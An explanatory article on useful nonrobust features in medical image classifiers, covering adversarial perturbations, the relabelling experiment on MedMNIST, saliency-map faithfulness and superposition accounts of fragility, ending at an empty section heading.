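# Trusting and explaining medical image predictions that rest on fragile, uninterpretable features

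## What are fragile, uninterpretable image features?

A neural network for medical images is a program that takes the pixel values of a scan and returns a prediction, usually a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Developers train it on a large set of past scans with known diagnoses, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions mostly match those diagnoses. They do not specify which signs of disease it should use. Some of the image patterns it learns to use are ones a radiologist would recognise, such as a dense mass with a ragged edge, while others look like noise to any human viewer. The noise-like patterns still predict the diagnosis well on ordinary scans, but a change to the image too slight to notice can make them indicate the wrong one.

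Researchers call these noise-like patterns useful nonrobust features. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found them in all five collections of medical images they searched, and asked whether a physician should trust a prediction that rests on them. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from earlier work on photographs of everyday objects.

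### How a network turns a scan into a prediction

To a computer, a greyscale scan is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and a CT or MRI volume is a stack of such grids. Older systems reduced the grid to measurements that people had designed beforehand. *Shallow and deep learning classifiers in medical image analysis* gives texture, shape and relationships between grey levels as examples. When a fixed formula computes such a measurement from a region of a scan, the result is called a radiomic feature. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration note that these older systems were easy to understand, because the developers had put in the relevant features themselves, but limited in what they could do.

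A neural network learns its own measurements during training. Convolutional networks, which are widely used for medical images, contain many small square templates. *The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases* describes how the network slides each template across the image and records a high number wherever the patch underneath matches. A pooling step then shrinks the resulting map of matches while keeping its main content. Further layers repeat these steps on the maps, and the measurements become more abstract with each round. This process turns the scan into a list of numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction.

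The form of that prediction varies. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a network for detecting faint inserts in CT images of a plastic test object. The network's last step converts the sum into a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) uses a breast MRI classifier with a newer design, the vision transformer, which cuts each slice into patches and relates the patches to one another. The overall structure is still much the same, with one component that turns each slice into features and another that merges the slices. The output is one of three classes, no lesion, benign or malignant.

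### Useful, robust and nonrobust features

The standard definitions come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). A feature is any function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a single number. The roundness of a nodule is a feature, and so is the brightness of one particular pixel minus the brightness of another, even if no one would think to measure it. In a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues treat the numbers that enter the last layer as the features.

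Take a diagnosis with two possible answers, and let the label *y* be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for patients without it. Shift and scale every feature so that its average over all patients is 0 and its variance is 1, which makes features comparable. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho .$$

The product of *y* and *f(x)* is positive when the feature points to the correct diagnosis and negative when it points to the other one. 𝔼 stands for the average over all patients, so the formula measures whether the feature points to the correct diagnosis on average, and how strongly.

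For robustness the definition adds an opponent. Let δ be a change to the image and Δ(*x*) the set of changes that the opponent may make to image *x*. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma .$$

The term "inf" means the lowest value that the opponent can reach. For every patient, the opponent, who knows the true diagnosis, picks the permitted change that damages the feature most, and the feature must still point toward the correct diagnosis on average. A useful nonrobust feature passes the first test by a clear margin but fails the second for every γ, however small. Mouton and colleagues adapt the idea to more than two diagnoses by calling a feature nonrobust if it correlates with a different class after the damaging change.

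Whether a feature counts as fragile depends on which changes the opponent may make. The usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a limit ε, which Mouton and colleagues set to 4/255. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and software commonly rescales these values to between 0 and 1. A limit of 4/255 therefore lets each pixel become lighter or darker by at most 4 grey levels, about 1.6% of the range from black to white. All the pixels may change at once, some becoming lighter and others darker.

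That number is a convention, and studies use different ones. Mouton and colleagues repeated their work at 8/255, a common choice for photographs, while *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) used limits from 5/255 down to 0.2/255. A change of 0.2/255 is a fifth of a grey level, which would be lost when the image is saved in the ordinary 8-bit format. A feature can be robust at one limit and nonrobust at another, so either label means little without a stated limit.

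An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, within a set limit, computed to make a model err as badly as possible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick method that works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves the pixel by the full limit in that direction. Mouton and colleagues used a stronger version that takes up to 100 smaller steps and recomputes the directions each time. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer computes such perturbations throughout training and makes the model learn from the altered scans. This discourages the model from relying on nonrobust features.

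### An example with 2,500 pixels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a small mathematical model to explain why a network would learn features that are so easy to overturn. An invented clinical version of the model can be followed with only school statistics.

Suppose that half of all patients have a disease. Their scans contain a visible sign, coded as +1 or −1, that indicates the correct diagnosis in 90% of patients. The scans also contain 2,500 pixels that look like grain. Each pixel's value is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a small shift, which is +0.04 in patients with the disease and −0.04 in patients without it. A positive value means lighter in some pixels and darker in others, so the shifts do not brighten the scan overall.

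A single pixel is almost useless for diagnosis because its value has the correct sign only 51.6% of the time. Averaging 2,500 independent pixels divides the noise by 50, the square root of 2,500, but leaves the lean of 0.04 unchanged. The lean is then twice the noise's standard deviation of 0.02, so the average has the correct sign in 97.7% of patients, which makes the grain a better diagnostic test than the visible sign.

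If an opponent shifts every pixel by 0.08 in the wrong direction, the change in any single pixel is lost in noise more than ten times larger. But the average goes from leaning 0.04 in the right direction to leaning 0.04 in the wrong direction, and its accuracy drops to 2.3%. If the opponent also shifts the visible sign by 0.08, a value of +1 becomes 0.92, which is still positive, so the sign remains correct in 90% of patients.

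| Feature | Usefulness | Accuracy | Usefulness after the worst change of 0.08 | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sign | 0.80 | 90% | 0.72 | 90% |
| One pixel | 0.04 | 51.6% | −0.04 | 48.4% |
| Average of 2,500 pixels | 0.89 | 97.7% | −0.89 | 2.3% |

The usefulness values are the averages from the two formulas, after scaling each feature to a variance of 1. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that for simple additive features like these, the second value equals the first minus the product of the limit and a fragility score. The score measures how far the feature can move, relative to its normal spread, for each unit of permitted change. It is 1 for the visible sign and about 22.4 for the pixel average, so the pixel average's second value is 0.89 − 0.08 × 22.4, which matches the −0.89 in the table, allowing for rounding. At a limit of 0.04 its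 second value would be zero, and at any smaller limit it would count as robust.

The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.08 at random, the movements cancel and the average is still right 97.7% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in any model that adds up weighted pixels, many imperceptible changes aligned with the weights add up to one large change in the output, while random noise of the same size often has almost no effect.

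On these scans, a model that uses only the visible sign errs in 10% of patients, a model that uses only the pixels errs in 2.3%, and the best possible combination of the two errs in about 1.2%. Training that counts only correct predictions favors a model that uses the pixels, because ignoring them would lower accuracy by almost nine percentage points. In the formal account by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and nonrobust features, and only a feature's usefulness matters.

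The pixels also dominate the best combination. In log-odds, a measure of the weight of evidence, the sign contributes 2.2 and the pixels typically about 8, so the pixels usually determine the prediction when the two disagree. An opponent who shifts the pixels but not the sign reduces this model's accuracy from 98.8% to about 7%. A cleverer way of combining the same evidence would not help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for models of this kind of data with a sign that is right 90% of the time, accuracy under attack is at most nine times the ordinary error rate, which limits accuracy to about 11% here.

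In real scans, neighbouring pixels tend to share their noise, so averaging helps less than in the example. A network's features are also more complicated than an average. The arithmetic still shows that a feature can be highly accurate and very fragile without any fault in the training. Experiments are needed to find out whether medical images contain such features.

### Two defects that tend to occur together

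The pixel average is uninterpretable, because a person cannot read it, and fragile, because a small change reverses it. Either defect could in principle occur alone. For example, a texture score might hold steady under every small change to the pixels and still mean nothing to a physician. A feature with neither defect can also be a bad basis for a diagnosis, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. Such a feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

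Fragile features that a physician can read are much rarer. Researchers limit the size of the change to an image so that people do not notice it. If a physician could read a feature off the scan, and a permitted change turned it from "disease" to "no disease", the physician would see the scan change. So if a feature flips under an invisible change, the physician could not have been reading it. Ilyas and colleagues call such features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible", and Mouton and colleagues likewise describe unreadability as a side effect of brittleness. Tsipras and colleagues argue conversely that because people already ignore small pixel changes, a model that must also ignore them should end up with features closer to human perception.

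The example adds a more mechanical reason. Evidence spread thinly over thousands of pixels is hard to see because it is far weaker than the noise at each pixel, and it is easy to override for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a very simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after the most damaging change of a quarter of the black-to-white range per pixel. A change of that size is visible, though people can still read the digits. To a human observer, the pattern of the change did not look related to 3s and 7s.

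*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that nonrobust features rest on the same underlying patterns that more robust features capture, which would make them something like a garbled version of signs people know. Goh showed that the formal definition also has a weakness. A blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and nonrobust, although all its value comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that such mixtures could not explain their main experiment, in which networks learned from deliberately mislabelled images and still classified ordinary ones well. Goh's objection to the definition seems right, so failing the second formula does not by itself prove that a feature's useful content is unreadable.

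### Changes that nobody chose

Hospitals rarely face an attacker who computes perturbations, but they do change scanners, settings and patient groups. A difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is used on is called a distribution shift. Mouton and colleagues separate the two problems, noting that a feature that fails under a deliberately chosen change is not necessarily sensitive to an accidental one. They tested accidental changes separately, including altered contrast, added noise, blur and image compression. Balli and colleagues similarly distinguish robustness to perturbed inputs from generalisability, which means performance on data from other populations or imaging protocols.

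In the 2,500-pixel example, a little extra random noise does no harm. But suppose a new low-dose protocol doubles the noise in every pixel from 1 to 2 and leaves the visible sign as clear as before. The pixel average is now right in 84.1% of patients, which is worse than the sign, but a model trained on images from the old scanner still gives more weight to the pixels.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

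A physician who wants to know what a prediction rests on depends on an explanation of the model, and an explanation can be good in two different ways. It is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses these terms for language software, and they have since spread to medical imaging. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity" and measure plausibility by agreement with what a human expert would mark on the image.

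Suppose the best model from the example predicts disease, and software produces a saliency map, a heat map of how much each region of the scan affected the prediction. The map highlights the visible sign, which a radiologist would find plausible, but that sign typically supplied only about a fifth of the evidence. A faithful map would show 2,500 faint dots resembling static. Ilyas and colleagues concluded from cases like this that explanations of models that rely on nonrobust features cannot be expected to be both meaningful to people and faithful.

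An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights the background scores badly on plausibility, but it is perfectly faithful and helps people discover the flaw.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human approval measures only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or the image. Poolpol and colleagues describe a common test, which alters the region that an explanation map highlights and checks whether the prediction changes. If it hardly changes, the map was wrong about the model, even if it looked sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg add that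 every explanation loses some information because it simplifies the model. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

Explanations can also be either post hoc or built-in. A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished model, as most saliency maps are. A built-in explanation is part of how the model predicts. For instance, a model may first predict named findings, such as a mass or fluid in the lung, and then compute the diagnosis from those findings alone. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that a built-in explanation is faithful. They cite attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the input influences another in some networks. Several research groups had treated these weights as explanations until later tests cast doubt on their faithfulness.

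## Do medical image models rely on fragile features?

Tiny perturbations can reverse the output of medical image models. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, credit Finlayson and colleagues with showing this for chest X-ray and skin image classifiers in 2019. Also in 2019, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* reported that medical classifiers could be easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs.

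A successful attack does not prove that a model relies on useful nonrobust features, though. The perturbation may reverse a pattern that predicts the disease, or it may exploit a quirk that the network picked up by accident, for instance by fitting chance details of its training set. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that both happen. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations of the accidental kind, which fooled one network but not others and contained nothing that a new network could learn from. Better training might remove a quirk without lowering accuracy, whereas removing a useful feature may lower it.

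### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues devised a test that tells the two apart. It goes as follows:

1. Train a network on ordinary images with their true labels.
2. For each training image, draw a target class at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the network predict that class.
3. Give the altered image the target class as its new label, and throw the true label away.
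4. Train a new network on the altered images and new labels only.
5. Test the new network on untouched images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the labels shuffled. Some chest X-rays that plainly show pneumonia may be labelled "healthy", while others are not. A network that could learn only from what a radiologist sees would do no better than chance, because only the perturbations consistently match the new labels. If the perturbations merely exploit quirks of the first network, the second network learns to recognise those quirks, which don't help it classify untouched images. If it does classify untouched images well, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in those images and predict the true class.

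Ilyas and colleagues first ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The new network classified 63.3% of untouched photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for an ordinarily trained network and 10% for guessing. On nine classes selected from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the new network scored 87.9% and the ordinary one 96.6%. The researchers limited the total size of each perturbation rather than the change to any one pixel. For CIFAR-10, the limit is equivalent to changing every colour value by a little over 2 grey levels.

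### Robust features can leak into the new labels

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the new network might have learned from faint traces of robust features. The visible sign from the 2,500-pixel example shows how this could happen. The labels were chosen at random so that robust features such as the sign would be useless for predicting them. But a perturbation computed toward "disease" also raises the sign by 0.08, and one computed toward "healthy" lowers it by 0.08, so in the relabelled set the sign is slightly higher, on average, in scans labelled "disease". A simple network could learn from this small difference that a higher sign means disease, which is correct for 90% of patients with unaltered scans.

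To measure the leak, Goh trained a simple classifier on the relabelled photographs using only ten provably robust features, and it got 23.5% of the untouched photographs right. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features could leak more. He compares it with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet score. The leak looks more serious next to the 63.3% for CIFAR-10. In a control by Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations and the new network still reached 25.2%, which also suggests a leak.

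Engstrom and colleagues called the concern valid and replied that a second version of the experiment already addressed it. In that version, every image of one class gets the label of the next class in the list. Robust features predict these new labels very well, so a network that learns from them will misclassify unmodified images as the next class in the list.

The new network still got 43.7% of untouched photographs right, and its answer matched the shifted label for only 16.2%. Goh's robust features scored 6.81% in this version, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that nonrobust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy. The reply seems sufficient for photographs. It also shows, as the random version cannot, that a network able to learn from either kind of feature relied on the nonrobust ones.

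### Five kinds of medical image

Mouton and colleagues ran the random version on five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of medical images at small standard sizes. The tasks are to distinguish tissue types on microscope slides (PathMNIST), find pneumonia on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), classify retinal cross-sections (OctMNIST), name the organ in a CT slice (OrganSMNIST) and classify breast ultrasound images (BreastMNIST).

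They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and used the same convolutional design, WRN-16-8, for every network. They trained each network from scratch because a pretrained network would have brought in features learned from other images. They kept only the training scans that the first network classified correctly, and perturbed each one within their usual limit of 4/255. They tried 32 combinations of training settings for each of the first and second networks, and chose among them using separate validation images.

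Mouton and colleagues scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so always predicting the most common class scores no better than chance. The network trained on relabelled scans reached 59.24% on untouched PathMNIST images, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine tissue types. On PneumoniaMNIST it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also scored well above chance on the other three tasks. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 raised some scores and lowered others, but all stayed well above chance.

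Goh's objection applies here too, since Mouton and colleagues did not run the fixed version. Leakage seems unlikely to explain a score 48 points above chance, but nobody has measured it on these images, so the 59.24% may overstate what nonrobust features contribute. For pneumonia, Mouton and colleagues don't say whether the random draw could return the true class. If it could not, every X-ray received the opposite label, because there are only two classes. That would amount to the fixed version, and leakage could not explain the 81.62%. If the draw could return the true class, leakage remains possible. This reading fits better with their description of the robust features as uncorrelated with the new labels.

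### What happens when a network ignores them

The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features can be enough for a fairly accurate prediction, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them when robust features are also available. To investigate this, Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features.

They tested both networks on normal scans, on corrupted scans and under attack. The corrupted scans came from MedMNIST-C, a copy of the MedMNIST test images with blur, noise and other artificial damage. Scores on these scans are averaged over all the kinds of damage. The attack used the 4/255 limit and combined several methods, so that a network could not appear robust just because one method failed on it.

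| Task | Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Normal | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST | Corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| PathMNIST | Under attack | 0% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Normal | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST | Corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| OctMNIST | Under attack | 0% | 59.00% |

The ordinary network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one on normal scans in all five tasks, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but less accurate on corrupted scans in four of the five, by as much as 33 points. On corrupted retinal scans from OctMNIST, which has four classes, the ordinary network scored 27.72%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

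Under attack, the ordinary networks got every scan wrong except one breast ultrasound, while the adversarially trained ones kept accuracies between 57% and 74%. Guessing would do much better than the ordinary networks did, so on practically every scan, a change of 4 grey levels per pixel can override whatever robust evidence they use. Some of that weakness may come from quirks like those Nakkiran built, so the near-zero accuracy doesn't measure how much the networks rely on useful features.

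Pneumonia was the exception, because the adversarially trained network did not have the best score on corrupted X-rays and the network trained on relabelled scans also held up well. An opponent could completely reverse whatever the relabelled-scan network had learned, but blur and noise did it little harm. On normal X-rays it scored 81.62%, only two points below the adversarially trained network's 83.68%. The two networks learned from largely different evidence, but a physician could not have told them apart by accuracy alone.

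The gap of 2 to 12 points is only a rough guide to how much nonrobust features add, because adversarial training changes more than which features a model uses. Ilyas and colleagues discuss theoretical work in which learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an ordinary one, so part of the gap may come from small training sets.

The advantage on corrupted scans is also uncertain. Mouton and colleagues did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy scans, a common precaution called data augmentation, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. Their best evidence that fragile features cause the drop is that the performance of the networks trained on relabelled scans generally fell in the same way, to only slightly above chance on every task except pneumonia.

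### A kidney on CT

Mouton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CT slice of a right kidney. They made saliency maps for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using both the original slice and a perturbed copy that the ordinary network misclassified. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on anatomy relevant to the kidney and stayed much the same on the copy. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed a lot between the two images.

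The maps are consistent with the other results, but they come from a single slice, and the comparison favours the adversarially trained network. Each map shows what affected the score of the class that the network predicted. The ordinary network predicted a different organ on the perturbed copy, so its two maps explain scores for different classes and would be expected to differ somewhat even if both were perfectly faithful. The noise-like look of its map for the original slice is more informative, because no perturbation had altered that prediction.

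### Would larger scans make a difference?

The tiny images are the main reason for caution. When an adult chest X-ray is shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers roughly a centimetre of chest, and a small nodule nearly disappears. Without many of the signs a radiologist would use, a network may rely more on whatever else predicts the label. If so, full-size scans would reduce the reliance on fragile features.

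But larger scans also give a model more pixels from which to combine faint evidence, as in the 2,500-pixel example. A 384-by-384 image has 144 times as many pixels as those of Mouton and colleagues. Photographs give some support to this second argument, since the relabelled network came closer to ordinary accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. But the classes also differed, and both scores come from the random version, which risks leakage.

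Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for larger and three-dimensional scans and for vision transformers, but say this remains to be verified. They studied only classification, not tasks such as outlining a tumour, and they used artificial corruptions. A test on scans from another hospital would show more directly whether the robust networks' advantage holds in practice.

### Transformers and foundation models

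Nobody seems to have repeated the relabelling experiment on medical images at clinical resolution. For larger images and newer designs, the evidence comes from attacks, which show that a model is vulnerable but not whether the patterns that make it vulnerable are useful.

In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) attacked a vision transformer that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They adjusted the pixels of each photograph until the network's internal features resembled those of a photograph with a different diagnosis, while keeping every change within a set limit. With a limit of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. On another retinal dataset, labelled only as normal or diseased, it fell from 87.2% to about 27%.

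The network gave the altered photograph the second photograph's diagnosis in roughly three quarters of cases. The attack could therefore usually steer the network toward a chosen diagnosis, as the second step of the relabelling experiment requires. Shams and colleagues did not train a new network on the altered photographs, which would have shown whether the patterns predict disease in unaltered ones.

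The evidence from pathology is stronger, though still indirect. Many developers build on foundation models, large networks pretrained on up to millions of slides, and add a small classifier for each task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, used one such model, UNI2-h, to compute a single faint noise pattern, then added it to every image. On patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the accuracy of UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, close to guessing. The pattern also reduced the accuracy of models that weren't used to compute it. Virchow2 fell from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. On tumour images from an unrelated collection, the seven models tested lost about 20% in accuracy.

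This kind of transfer would be expected if the models had learned the same nonrobust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on photographs relabelled by the fixed rule, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations. New networks learned nothing from Nakkiran's perturbations, which did not transfer.

The pathology result has other possible explanations. Most pathology foundation models are vision transformers with similar training, so they may share a weakness of the design. Wang and colleagues also chose their pattern to scramble a model's features, not to turn the evidence for one tissue into evidence for another, and the models' wrong answers did not settle on any one class. Scrambling a model's features in this way reveals little about which features it normally uses.

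Models that answer written questions about scans are also vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that models given ordinary fine-tuning on medical images score high on normal images but drop to about 25% accuracy under attack. Adversarially fine-tuned versions remain accurate.

Studies disagree on whether transformers are more or less fragile than convolutional networks. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found a transformer much more vulnerable than two convolutional networks on skin images, although adversarial training brought its accuracy on attacked images back to 90.0%. Shams and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the opposite. Curl and colleagues also report higher attack success against transformers, but they tested networks trained on everyday photographs and never fine-tuned on medical images, so their result is weak evidence about how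 medical models behave.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests that medical models in general might be especially fragile because diagnosis often depends on subtle textures and minute differences in brightness, which a small perturbation easily disrupts. This hypothesis assumes that the attacks interfere with real signs of disease. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cautions that computed perturbations can introduce patterns unrelated to anatomy, physiology or how a scanner acquires an image.

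## Are fragile features signs of disease, traces of the scanner or quirks of the network?

The relabelling experiment suggests that some fragile patterns predict the diagnosis in untouched scans, but it doesn't show where they come from. A faint texture might be an early effect of the disease, in which case a model that uses it adds information the radiologist lacks. The same texture might instead come from the machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients, and the model would then fail on scans from other machines. Some attacks, like those Nakkiran constructed, may exploit a quirk of one network and involve no such pattern.

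Researchers have argued about these possibilities mostly with photographs and small artificial networks, so their findings carry over to scans only with caution.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that nonrobust features are real patterns in the data, and that their fragility reflects a mismatch with human perception rather than a malfunction.

A second experiment supported the claim. For each training photograph, the researchers took another at random and adjusted its pixels until its internal features in an adversarially trained network matched those of the first. The rebuilt image kept the features that network used, but its other content no longer correlated with the label. Networks trained normally on the rebuilt images resisted attacks fairly well, which suggests that fragility comes at least partly from the data.

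Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10 and found that the protection was weak. At a limit of 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images classified 42.2% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They concluded that the rebuilt images still contained nonrobust features. They also repeated the relabelling experiment successfully, with accuracy of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule, so the main evidence for real nonrobust features still holds.

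But "real" here means only that the pattern correlates with the label in new images from the same source. A trace of the scanner passes that test as easily as a sign of disease does if the new images come from the same hospitals.

### Shortcuts of one training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help a network no matter how the network is trained. Supervised training relies on labels, while self-supervised training uses tasks that need none, such as matching two altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise.

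Li and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the nonrobust features of a supervised network. They trained networks on it with supervised learning and with each of the three self-supervised tasks, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's learned features. The relative score is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same method reached on ordinary photographs. The lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for nonrobust features and 0.791 for robust ones. For supervised training alone, the scores from Ilyas and colleagues' results are nearly equal, at 0.823 for nonrobust features and 0.854 for robust ones.

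Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between different network designs with supervised training but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues therefore call nonrobust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they are of little use outside one training method.

A self-supervised method could also miss a meaningful pattern because it is faint. In the 2,500-pixel example, the shift of 0.04 accounts for about 0.16% of a pixel's variance. A network that learns by filling in missing pixels gains almost nothing from learning this shift, even though the average of all the pixels is an accurate test. The experiment is good evidence that nonrobust features are hard to learn without labels, but much weaker evidence that they are false signs.

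### Too many features in too little space

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small networks, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They also found evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples.

In this account, each feature is a direction in the space of the layer's numbers. If the layer has two numbers, that space is flat, like a sheet of paper. Two features can lie on it at right angles, so that changing one doesn't change the other, but any further feature has to point at least partly along or against at least one of them.

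Suppose such a layer must represent five findings. Draw five arrows of length 1 from the centre of the paper, 72 degrees apart, for pneumonia, fluid, fracture, enlarged heart and hernia, in that order. The layer multiplies each arrow by the strength of that finding in the scan and adds the results into a single arrow. To read a finding back, the network measures how far this sum extends along the finding's own arrow:

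$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \cos\theta_{ij}$$

Here *a* is the strength of a finding and θ is the angle between two arrows. The second term is interference from the other findings. A neighbouring arrow adds 0.31 of its finding's strength to the reading, and an arrow 144 degrees away subtracts 0.81 of it. A scan with only pneumonia, at strength 1, therefore reads 1.00 for pneumonia and 0.31 for fluid. The network predicts the finding with the highest reading, so it correctly predicts pneumonia.

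| Change to the scan | Pneumonia reading | Fluid reading | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.31 | Pneumonia |
| Pneumonia down 0.3, fluid up 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.52 | Pneumonia |
| The same, plus fracture up 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | Fluid |

After the last change, the scan still contains more than twice as much evidence of pneumonia as of fluid. A little evidence of a fracture reverses the prediction because the fracture arrow points partly along the fluid arrow and strongly against the pneumonia arrow. If the layer had five numbers, all the arrows could be at right angles, and the readings would be 0.7 for pneumonia and 0.3 for fluid. When a real layer packs in hundreds of features, an attacker can nudge many of them at once, each by much less than 0.3.

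In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks work this way. They built small networks, including one that squeezes seven classes into two dimensions, and calculated the most damaging perturbation from the angles between the arrows. A standard attack found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

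Results from the same networks suggest why attacks transfer. When the inputs varied independently, different training runs arranged the arrows differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on another network. Strong correlations between the inputs forced every run into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the angles predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when the researchers compressed the ten classes into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when they used ten dimensions (0.16). Many medical classifiers choose between only a few diagnoses, so their last layer has more than enough dimensions to represent each one separately, and any harmful interference would have to arise among the features of earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues leave those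 layers mostly to future work, and claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is the usual cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has dimensions. In small networks that pack up to 100 features into 20 dimensions, more packing made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the packing. Nobody can measure packing directly in a full-size image network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small set of separate features. It did so more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which suggests less packing. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much superposition contributes in full-size networks.

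They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently, suggesting that perturbations are combinations of interfering features that are useful in their own right. A new network can learn from these combinations even if no separate class of invisible patterns exists. Stevinson and colleagues likewise point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it interferes with. A fragile feature might therefore be a sound sign of disease that the network stores in a way that makes it prone to interference.

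In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this account to nonrobust features. He gave a small network 100 artificial features, 30 strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as nonrobust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four settings he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. This suggests that robust networks are less crowded because they discard nonrobust features.

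The test was easy because the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones. The network's task was also to reproduce its input rather than predict a label, so "nonrobust" meant little more than "faint". In medical imaging, training that discards features because they are faint would remove faint signs of early disease along with scanner noise.

### Quirks and fragments

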